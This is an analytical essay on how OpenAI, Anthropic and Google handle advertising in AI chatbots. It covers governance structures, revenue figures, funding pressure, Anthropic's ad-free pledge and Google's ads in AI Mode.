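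OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, the sole power to appoint directors and a power to remove them. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, describes the removal power as non-exclusive. Other shareholders may therefore be able to dismiss a director in some circumstances, but only the Foundation could choose the replacement. Shareholder votes put little pressure on OpenAI, as at Meta. The Foundation would lose about 26 cents of each dollar of profit that OpenAI gave up by showing fewer ads, twice as much as Zuckerberg would lose at Meta.

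Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also serve on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. The Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman at the time of the restructuring, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. An earlier board had the votes to dismiss Altman, and did so in November 2023, but it could not run the company without its staff. It took him back within days, after most employees threatened to leave.

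### From "last resort" to launch

Altman made the "last resort" remark at Harvard in May 2024, when he also called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* traces what followed. In December 2024 Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said OpenAI had no active plans for advertising but was open to new sources of revenue. By April 2025 leaked internal forecasts included $1 billion from "free user monetization" in 2026 and $25 billion in 2029. That phrase could cover shopping commissions as well as ads, but OpenAI already expected revenue from users who did not pay for its products. In May 2025 it hired Fidji Simo, who had led the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed, to run its applications business.

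In mid-2025 Altman said he was "not totally against" ads. He also said OpenAI had no current plans for them, and that letting payment affect the chatbot's answers would be a "trust-destroying moment", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*.

In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over the quality of ChatGPT. Google's rival chatbot, Gemini, had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, and its newest model had beaten OpenAI's in industry tests. Altman told staff to postpone work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and an assistant called Pulse, and instead make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, according to Mediafax's *ChatGPT în Criză?*, a Romanian report on his memo.

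The delay cannot have been very long, because OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads and showed the first ones on 9 February, about ten weeks after the memo. The ads went to logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. By December OpenAI was selling ads in about 90 countries.

### Five principles and what they leave open

Simo set out five principles in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

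- Advertising supports OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate.
- OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalization, and OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid version without them.
- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

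Like Google's promises of 2004, these principles do not limit the number of ads. By August about 26 percent of ChatGPT's responses carried one, according to Similarweb data reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. If each of those responses had a single ad, there were 26 ads for every 100 responses, and ads made up about 21 percent of the combined total. Ads made up 19.7 percent of Facebook's feed in January 2025, after more than a decade of mobile ads. The comparison is loose because a response is usually much longer than a post, and the ChatGPT figure is one outside firm's estimate.

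The privacy principle restricts advertisers more than it restricts OpenAI. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company chooses ads using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads. When Meta brought ads to WhatsApp, it said it would not use the content of messages at all. OpenAI keeps ads away from topics such as health and politics, and its *Ad policies* list grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship among the sensitive contexts. To keep ads out of these contexts, OpenAI's software must recognise them from what the user has written.

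Outsiders cannot easily check the promise of independent answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users have no access to the training process, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI has tilted answers towards a product. No public evidence shows that it has. But the promise does not address Brin and Page's second worry from 1998, that ads weaken the incentive to improve free results. OpenAI first charged advertisers for views and then let them pay per click, and pay-per-click ads accounted for most spending by June, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* (2026). So OpenAI, like Google, earns nothing from these ads when a good free answer leaves the user no reason to click.

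In March OpenAI reported that, after 45 days, the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and few users dismissed the ads. This is encouraging, but Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully, so it is weak evidence of the eventual effect.

### What the ads earn

The table compares the run rate of ChatGPT's ads with OpenAI's total run rate. The ad figures come from Reuters and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The spring total comes from Semafor's *Why OpenAI’s slowdown isn’t as bad as it looks*, the August total from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026), and the later totals from Friar and the Wall Street Journal.

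| Time in 2026 | Ads ($ billion a year) | All revenue ($ billion a year) | Ads' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About six weeks after launch | 0.1 | about 25 | 0.4% |
| End of August | 1 | over 40 | about 2.5% |
| November, before the holiday sales | 2 | about 50 | about 4% |
| Cyber Monday, 30 November | 3 | about 50 | about 6% |

Friar said on 3 December that the last figure was scaled up from Cyber Monday alone and that she did not want to oversell it, according to *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet udn. American retailers advertise unusually heavily that day, so the $2 billion rate is a better guide to ordinary business.

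In April, OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion a year by the end of the decade. It will almost certainly miss the first figure. Even at an annual rate of $1 billion from launch through August, $2 billion from September through November and $3 billion in December, ads would bring in only about $1.3 billion in 2026.

The $100 billion figure implies a very different product. With 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion a year is less than $2 per user, while $100 billion would be about $83. More users and better ads could provide part of that fiftyfold increase, but OpenAI would also be under great pressure to show more ads and charge more for them.

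### The memo of 3 December

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff on 3 December 2026 that revenue would replace weekly active users as the company's most important business measure. According to Mint, he called the new measure "time-discounted revenue". For example, if the same spending could bring in more weekly users in one region or more expected future revenue in another, OpenAI should choose the revenue, all else being equal. The free and cheaper versions would stay, but OpenAI would sometimes build new capabilities for paying customers first.

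Brockman described weekly users as a "proxy metric" that needs a second step before it produces revenue. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also asked staff to plan around a six-month horizon instead of a two-year one. OpenAI would still make some long-term bets, such as drug development.

Time-discounted revenue is the sum of expected future revenue, with later revenue given less weight. With a yearly discount rate *r*, revenue of *R* in *t* years counts as *R*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. In principle, this measure includes the revenue lost when ads eventually drive users away. In the model from the first section, suppose users need a year to react, so that revenue is *a*(60 − 2*a*) in the first year and *a*(60 − 3*a*) in every later one. A company that maximizes time-discounted revenue over all future years would choose 10.3 ads per hour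 at a discount rate of 10 percent, close to the long-run best of 10. Even at 50 percent, it would choose only about 11.3. A team that counts only the next six months of revenue would choose 15.

The measure is therefore fairly sound, and the shorter planning period is the greater danger. How great depends largely on whether OpenAI's teams estimate the losses that build slowly or count only those they see within six months.

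Brockman also told staff to welcome the pressures that go with running a disciplined business and to resist those that "get in the way of the mission". This rule is hard to apply to advertising. OpenAI says that ads serve the mission by paying for free access, so a manager can defend almost any increase in ads as good for both the business and the mission. The memo is also in some tension with the January principle that trust and user experience come before revenue. The two are compatible if teams pursue revenue within a limit set by trust, but OpenAI has not said where that limit is.

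On the same day, The Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times) reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. Friar had put the run rate at close to $50 billion at the end of September. It was about the same at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal outlook. The newspaper's sources largely blamed a lukewarm response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

This resembles the shortfall behind Google's code yellow, but Brockman's reason was that a public company faces closer scrutiny of its business figures. OpenAI had announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed for a share offering, but said the listing "may be a while" because some things were probably easier to do as a private company (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). It now expects to list in 2027, and its managers are already preparing for share-price pressure.

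### How well funding pressure fits

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian summary of American press reports. Google's losses in 2000 were tiny by comparison, and Facebook was profitable when it raised its ad load. Of the companies discussed so far, OpenAI depends most on continued funding from investors.

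The timing also fits. In November 2025, shortly before deciding to launch ads, OpenAI had promised to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years and expected revenue of about $13 billion that year, according to The Daily Upside's *Trillion-Dollar Questions Bubble to the Top for OpenAI*. The first ads appeared the same month OpenAI began a funding round. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* reports that the round closed in March with $122 billion in commitments, including $50 billion from Amazon, most of it subject to later conditions. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that raises money almost constantly will always be close to a funding round.

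Ads have done little for OpenAI's finances so far. At $2 billion a year, they bring in $0.5 billion a quarter, less than 5 percent of the third-quarter loss. They are mainly useful for raising capital, because they promise later growth. According to udn, Friar said on 3 December that investors who meet her ask first about trust and then about how OpenAI will make money from its huge consumer audience. OpenAI can answer the second question with a forecast of $100 billion, whether or not the forecast comes true.

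OpenAI is also in no danger of running out of cash soon. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September and expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. If the whole balance is available to spend, it would last almost three years at that rate. The pressure comes from plans to spend much faster. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade, and OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 布罗克曼内部发话*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

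Investors were becoming harder to persuade by the end of the year. OpenAI had lowered its fundraising target to up to $20 billion and its proposed valuation to $1.25 trillion. It had raised $11 billion by early November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). If funding pressure drives advertising, OpenAI should expand its ads faster when capital is harder to get, and the Wall Street Journal reported plans for a wider rollout. But OpenAI had been expanding its ads all year, including when investors were eager, so the difficulty in raising money cannot explain the whole expansion.

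Much of the funding pressure behind OpenAI's need for advertising also comes from its leaders' ambitions. Friar said in late 2025 that the company could break even sooner if it wanted to. Its leaders chose to build data centres faster than its revenue could support, partly because rivals were building them too.

### What the code red shows about competition

The code red fits the first section's prediction that stronger rivals for users lead to fewer ads. But Altman also put off the shopping agents and Pulse, which users might have welcomed. This suggests that he was short of engineers' time more than he was worried that ads would drive people to Gemini. It supports Koum's argument that advertising takes up people who could have improved the product. In either case, competition for users only delayed the ads. OpenAI launched them in February, when Gemini was still a strong rival.

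But OpenAI needs more revenue to keep up with its rivals in the competition for capital and business customers. Google can pay for its AI from its profits. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter, though it counts some sales through cloud providers more generously than OpenAI does.

### Former Meta staff and the new target

Before the ads launched, The Decoder summarised a report by The Information that about 630 of OpenAI's 3,000 employees had previously worked at Meta. Several held senior posts, and OpenAI once surveyed staff on whether it was becoming "too much like Meta". Dave Dugan, who runs OpenAI's advertising sales, is also a former Meta executive. The same report described signs that engagement measures were influencing how researchers tuned ChatGPT's behaviour, which seems at odds with OpenAI's later principle on time spent.

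The order of events counts against culture as the original cause. The forecasts that included revenue from free users leaked before OpenAI hired Simo for the applications business, although she had joined its board in 2024. A company that has decided to sell ads would be expected to hire people who know how. Former Meta staff may well have sped up the expansion. PYMNTS noted that Meta took 17 years to pass $100 billion in yearly ad revenue, a level OpenAI hopes to reach by 2030.

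A team that pursues user numbers has some reason to resist ads, as Facebook's growth team did. Brockman's memo weakens that resistance at OpenAI by changing the company's main measure. Because most of the staff remain, the change also tests whether their habits outlast the old measure, which Facebook's history could not show. The test will be imperfect because OpenAI still plans to increase its weekly users.

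### Did Altman's change of mind matter?

In 2024 Altman called ads a last resort, which already allowed for them under financial strain. When he confirmed the plan in January 2026, he cited the cost of running AI systems and the wish to serve people who would rather not pay, according to Storyboard18. He may dislike ads as much as before and have changed only his estimate of what OpenAI could afford.

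The leaked forecasts also came before Altman's milder remarks of mid-2025, so his change of tone cannot have started the planning. He did influence the schedule, as the code red shows, and his objections may help explain why OpenAI separates ads from answers. Google's founders had a similar influence on the form of its first ads. But OpenAI's need for money largely explains why the ads came, and Altman's changed views add little to that explanation.

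Altman might have avoided ads by slowing spending on computing, limiting free use more tightly or charging more. His decision against these alternatives mattered more than his opinion of advertising.

### Paying for free access

OpenAI says ads pay for wide free access. Altman defended this argument in February 2026, after Anthropic ran a campaign against ads in AI. According to AIChief, he accused Anthropic of making an expensive product for "rich people" and wrote that "access creates agency".

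The argument has merit because most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, each answer costs money to produce, and a free version with ads is better than none for someone who cannot afford a subscription. But ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users before it carried any ads, and investors covered the losses. Ads shift some of that burden from investors to advertisers and the users who see them. OpenAI's reason is therefore compatible with funding pressure, since both start from the cost of serving people who do not pay.

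If OpenAI put access first, it would use the ad revenue to raise free limits and would serve poorer countries even where ads earn little. Brockman's rule on regions can favour richer countries instead. Suppose the same budget could attract either 10 million free users in a poor country, worth $1 each a year in ads, or 100,000 subscribers in a rich one at $20 a month. The rule would favour the subscribers, because they bring in $24 million a year and the free users $10 million. Brockman anticipated this concern, writing that the revenue helps make new capabilities cheaper and more widely available later. Free users can turn ads off, but then they get fewer free messages a day.

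### What the Foundation has done about ads

No public record shows that the Foundation approved, limited or refused ads. Not For Private Gain (2026) examined its oversight in September and found two formal requests to delay a model's release, both from the Foundation's safety committee. It listed no decision on advertising. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also serve on the company's board and may well have approved the ads there, but OpenAI has not published any such vote.

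The restructuring agreements require the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, such as changing the mission, selling major assets or creating new shares with votes for directors. Introducing ads is not one of them. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, but on other questions they can also weigh shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI has not explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security", so it is unclear whether the safety committee could object to, say, ads that reach people in distress.

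The Foundation could still replace the directors if it thought ads harmed the mission. As a public benefit corporation, OpenAI has more legal room to refuse revenue than Craigslist had. But the Foundation lacks independent capacity. In September it had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company.

The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth. At the end of 2025 its stake, including rights to further shares, was worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A year earlier the Foundation had about $14 million on hand. If OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, the Foundation will receive still more shares. Its directors can therefore support heavier advertising in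 good faith, reasoning that it will give the charity more to spend on curing diseases and reducing the harms of AI.

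## Anthropic: a promise of no ads after a stock-market listing

Anthropic promised on 4 February 2026 to keep ads out of its chatbot Claude, five days before ChatGPT showed its first ads. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and took it public on 19 November 2026. The company sold its shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Like Google and Meta, Anthropic now has a share price to consider, although outside shareholders cannot outvote its founders.

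### Who controls the company

At Google and Meta, the founders' votes come from shares they own. Anthropic has almost completely separated its founders' votes from the shares they own. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff, founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
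| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the founders' company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who form a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote stays fixed however many new shares Anthropic issues, whereas new shares can dilute a majority built on ten-vote shares. No single founder has the control Zuckerberg has at Facebook, because a majority of the seven decides how to cast the Class F vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Class F vote begins to lapse when two or fewer of the founders or their successors remain.

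Class F and Class A holders together elect three of the seven directors, so in practice the founders choose those three. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two of these seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. It has up to five trustees, including former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company.

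The trust's majority depends on the seventh director. The trust nominates this director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The Associated Press expected the founders to control that committee. Daniela Amodei sits on it. *Who controls powerful AI?* in The Standard notes that Nasdaq normally requires all members of a nominating committee to be independent directors but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder.

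Acting alone, the trust can therefore appoint or remove three of the seven directors. Its original design was to give it three of five seats (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Before the listing, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston asked whether the trust really elects a majority and answered "Kinda." The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

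Outside shareholders therefore cannot elect a board that favours ads or pass a resolution demanding them, but the structure does not forbid ads. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust cannot make management's everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of directors. If the founders decided to sell ads, the trust could replace three directors but would need the committee's help to replace a fourth.

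The Class F share also doesn't protect Anthropic from share-price pressure. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports share-based pay of $2.2 billion for about 5,300 people in the first half of 2026. That is roughly $415,000 each in six months, so a fall in the share price would hurt staff badly.

### What public benefit status permits

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

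This addresses part of the ruling in *eBay v. Newmark*, in which the judge held that directors of an ordinary company must promote its value for shareholders. Anthropic's directors could admit that ads would make shareholders richer and still refuse them for the users' sake. The difference matters most in a takeover, because courts seldom question ordinary decisions about what to sell. Gadinis gave the example of Twitter, whose directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's high offer. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered more than the price.

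Users cannot enforce the duty to balance these interests, because Delaware's statute lets only shareholders sue over it. Those shareholders must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's first closing price, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, so many investment funds could sue. They would probably lose, because the statute protects any informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

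The same leniency would protect directors who approved ads. OpenAI's business has the same legal form and sells ads, so the form cannot explain why Anthropic refuses them. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it. It created the trust to fill that gap.

Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public benefit status. Any such discount did not stop Anthropic from pricing the shares above its target range of $70 to $78, though there is no way to know what they would have sold for without that status.

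### The pledge of February 2026

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* says that Claude will remain free of ads. Users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations. Advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and the answers will not include product placements that users did not ask for.

Anthropic's ban on sponsored links is easy to check, since a single sponsored link would break it. OpenAI's principles include no equally simple test for the amount of advertising. Hidden influence on answers is as hard for outsiders to detect at Anthropic as at OpenAI.

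Anthropic argues that people tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine. In its example, when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic adds that even separate, labelled ads would give the company an incentive to keep people in the app, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also claims that advertising tends to expand once it becomes part of revenue targets, which the history of Google's 20 percent growth goal and Facebook's feed supports. Anthropic may still have made the pledge for commercial reasons rather than these.

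The pledge allows Anthropic to earn money from shopping in other ways. Anthropic plans features that help users "find, compare, or buy products", and it is particularly interested in having Claude complete purchases and bookings. It requires that the user, not an advertiser, start any interaction with an outside company.

That rule does not exclude commissions. Suppose a user asks Claude to book a hotel, and hotels pay Anthropic 5 percent of the bill. The user started the transaction and no hotel bought an ad, yet Anthropic would earn $15 from a $300 room and only $10 from a $200 one. The pledge says that Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer and that Anthropic would "like to preserve that". Such a commission would be hard to reconcile with that wish, but the wish does not prohibit it.

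Anthropic can withdraw the pledge. It made the pledge in a blog post, and the public purpose in its charter does not mention advertising. After a passage on paying for wider access without ads, the post says, "Should we need to revisit this approach, we'll be transparent about our reasons". The prospectus repeats that Anthropic has "chosen" not to bring the pressure of advertising into Claude. Investors can hold a company to the accuracy of such a statement when it was made, but the statement does not prevent Anthropic from choosing differently later.

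Anthropic would lose some of its reputation if it withdrew the pledge, whatever its original motive, because it has paid to be known for refusing ads. It advertised the pledge during the Super Bowl, the most expensive slot on American television, and its prospectus lists "monetization strategies that differ from those of certain competitors" among its distinguishing features. Its advertising spending rose from $33 million in 2024 to $147 million in 2025, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing*.

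### How much ads could add

Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly without advertising. The table combines prospectus figures reported by Rijo, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.4 | −3.0 |
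| 2025 | 4.6 | −8.1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 1.0 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 |

Of the $16.3 billion in revenue from the first half of 2026, $13.1 billion came from usage fees, which depend on how much work Claude does for each customer. The rest came from subscriptions. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each generated at least $100,000 of revenue over the previous year. According to the prospectus, serving businesses earns more than serving consumers.

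ChatGPT's ads were earning about $2 billion a year in November. Even if Anthropic could match that, it would add only about 3 percent to its revenue, which was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. If the ads also made business customers trust Claude less, a 3.7 percent fall in usage fees would wipe out the gain. Ads in a free consumer app might not worry a bank that uses Claude to write software, but even a small risk of losing business revenue could make them a poor bargain.

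Free users give Anthropic its best commercial reason to run ads. The company pays for every answer they receive, and it acknowledges in its prospectus that they may never become paying customers. Anthropic counts the cost of serving them as sales and marketing, according to analysts cited in Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas*. That makes sense as long as enough free users later subscribe or persuade their employers to buy Claude. If they stop doing so, Anthropic will be paying to serve people who bring in no revenue.

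The larger worry is the cost of computing. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and some contracts run until 2045. About $70 billion is due within a year. *Anthropic-IPO*, a report by the German site finanzen.net, puts the total at $901 billion, with $452 billion due by the end of 2030.

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share offering and a private sale of shares to other technology companies then brought in about $105 billion before fees. Together these sums are more than three times the commitments due in the next year and slightly more than half of those due by the end of 2030. The rest must come from customers or new investors. Anthropic is under much less funding pressure than OpenAI, but it could return quickly if sales stopped growing.

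### Conviction or a business that needs no ads

Anthropic may refuse ads because its founders think they are harmful and its structure lets them act on that belief. Another possible reason is that it sells mainly to businesses and developers, so it gives up little by refusing. Analysts at Constellation Research took the pledge as a sign of Anthropic's focus on business customers.

Both readings predict everything Anthropic has done so far about advertising. A founder who opposed ads on principle would keep them out of Claude, announce the decision and repeat it to investors. A manager would do the same after calculating that ads would add 3 percent to revenue and annoy the customers who provide the rest.

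Supporters of the first reading can point to other revenue that Anthropic has turned down. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it chose not to develop image and video generators, which it calls commercially attractive, so that it could use its computing capacity for research and safety. But computing capacity was also scarce, so a company with no concern for safety might have made the same choice. In the third quarter, Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of capacity at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, according to finanzen.net.

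The founders' finances don't settle whether Anthropic will keep its promise. The founders hold about 1.7 billion shares, including some options, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly 9 percent of the company once all promised shares are issued, so they would lose about 9 cents of each dollar of profit that Anthropic gave up by refusing ads. They have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, which would reduce their loss to about 2 cents. They therefore have little personal reason to want ads, but this also means their refusal reveals little about the strength of their convictions. The charities would gain from a higher share price, so a founder could also argue for ads on charitable grounds, as OpenAI's Foundation can.

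Advertising money also helps support an ad-free Claude. Google and Amazon run two of the world's largest advertising businesses, and each holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Rijo notes that the two companies are also Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing and resell its models. Their Class N shares carry no ordinary votes, so they cannot use those shares to push for ads. They might not want ads in Claude anyway, since it would then compete with them for advertisers.

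### What critics expect after the listing

Several marketing consultants told Digiday they expected Anthropic to change its mind. Shirley Marschall thought that once Claude recommends products, retailers will offer to pay for placement, and she doubted that Anthropic would refuse the money. Jonathan D'Souza Rauto compared Anthropic to Apple, which had a reputation for disliking advertising and later expanded its own advertising. Both were outsiders making informed guesses.

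Digiday also names Netflix, Snap and OpenAI as companies that abandoned their resistance to ads. Snap and OpenAI were still private when they started selling ads, so only Netflix shows what may happen to a company that already has public shareholders.

Netflix refused to sell advertising for years. In January 2020 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, told investors that there was no easy money in it, since Netflix would have to take the business from Google, Facebook and Amazon. In April 2022 Netflix reported that it had lost 200,000 subscribers in a quarter, its first loss in more than a decade. This was less than 0.1 percent of its subscribers, but Netflix also forecast the loss of 2 million more. Hastings said the same day that he was now open to a cheaper plan with ads. Netflix's shares fell 35 percent the next day, and that November it launched a plan with ads for $6.99 a month in the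 United States.

Slowing growth and investors' reaction to it were enough to make Netflix introduce ads, even though it was profitable, in no danger of running out of money, and not forced to by a shareholder vote. The Class F share would not protect Anthropic from the same pressure. Hastings, who rejected ads at Netflix and later accepted them, is now Anthropic's lead independent director.

Netflix is a poor comparison for Anthropic because their revenue comes from different sources. Netflix earned almost all its revenue from households, and a cheaper plan with ads could win back those that found it too expensive. For Anthropic, the equivalent shock would be a drop in business use. A 10 percent fall in usage fees would reduce its revenue by about $5.4 billion a year, and ad revenue equal to ChatGPT's would replace less than half of that. Cutting prices or computing costs would be a more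 obvious response than selling ads.

Ads might also change a chatbot's advice, whereas a commercial before a film doesn't change the film. Hastings had rejected ads mainly because he thought they were a poor business, so he could accept them when the business changed. Anthropic, however, would have to take back its statement to users that ads are incompatible with what it wants Claude to be. It concedes that ads users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of its objections. A cheaper Claude subscription with ads, like Netflix's, would be the easiest change to defend, but it would still break the pledge as written.

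Other observers think Anthropic can keep its pledge. Alex Tait, founder of the consultancy Entropy, told Digiday that trust and impartiality matter a lot to business customers, and that Anthropic is already close to covering its operating costs without ads. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, thought Anthropic was right to put its brand first while most American internet users had yet to take up chatbots and could easily switch between them. Rob Webster of TAU Marketing Solutions expected Anthropic to earn money from advertising by selling tools to the companies that plan and buy ads. The pledge allows this, and Anthropic says its models already help customers in that industry.

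### Where the two readings would part

A fall in business revenue would be the clearest test of whether Anthropic's promise depends on commercial interest or its founders' convictions. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can reduce their use at short notice. If several left while computing bills were falling due, a company guided by commercial interest would show ads to its free users as soon as the ads were worth more than the trust it would lose. Founders with strong convictions would first limit free use, raise prices or build fewer data centres.

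The readings would also imply different behavior if ads became much more valuable. If ads earned the $83 per user a year that OpenAI's forecast for 2030 implies, and Claude had 200 million free users by then, refusing them would cost Anthropic almost $17 billion a year. Continued refusal would then be far better evidence of conviction than anything Anthropic has done so far, unless ads would cause large numbers of business customers to leave.

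Commissions may be an earlier test, because Anthropic can accept them without formally breaking its pledge. A company protecting its revenue would take them wherever customers did not object, while one that meant what it wrote about incentives would refuse them, or at least ensure that Claude's recommendations could not affect what it earned.

A disagreement between the founders and the trust would help show whether the founders' convictions or the company's governance keeps ads out. If the founders wanted ads and the trust stopped them, governance would be the reason. If most of the founders left and their successors soon introduced ads, the founders' views had probably been keeping ads out. If the business model is the reason, the founders' departure should change little as long as firms and developers still provide most of the revenue.

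## Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and Perplexity: AI products under other forms of control

A nonprofit oversees OpenAI, and a trust elects much of Anthropic's board. The companies behind four rival products have neither arrangement. Founders control the companies that make Gemini, Meta AI and Grok, while Perplexity is a smaller private company funded by venture capital.

### Ads in Google Search and in the Gemini app

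Alphabet, Google's parent, pays for its AI largely from its own profits, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin still held a slight majority of its votes in 2025. Google's search engine offers AI Overviews, which are short generated summaries, and AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions. The Gemini app is a separate assistant that had passed 1 billion monthly users by October 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Google shows ads in the search features but not in the app.

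Google began testing ads in AI Mode in the United States in May 2025. On 28 October 2026 it extended them to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Nigeria, and began showing American users ads in replies to follow-up questions (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). It also opened its AI answers to advertisers who use ordinary keyword targeting, for searches with a clear commercial purpose, such as "pool vacuum cleaners" (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews*). More advertisers can now bid for the same space, which tends to raise its price.

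Google dropped one limit on ads in AI Mode within months. Users can connect apps such as Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode to get more personal answers. In March 2026 Google said that people who connected apps saw no ads, and that this "isn't changing right now". By October it was testing ads for them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. Google says it does not base these ads directly on anyone's inbox or photo library, but it may use summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from them. For example, it could infer a trip from a Lisbon flight booking in someone's inbox and show hotels there. It excludes sensitive categories such as health and religion.

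Google says people click on sponsored products in AI Mode's lists about as often as on unpaid ones. They may find both equally useful, or they may overlook the label.

Google executives' statements about ads in the Gemini app have become less firm. In December 2025 Dan Taylor, a Google vice president, wrote that the app had no ads and that there were "no current plans to change that", according to a newsletter from the advocacy organisation Project Liberty. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, also said Google had no plans for ads in Gemini. He argued that an assistant which knows intimate details of people's lives must earn their trust, and worried that users would confuse its recommendations with advertising. By April Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, was saying only that Google would announce its plans at the right time.

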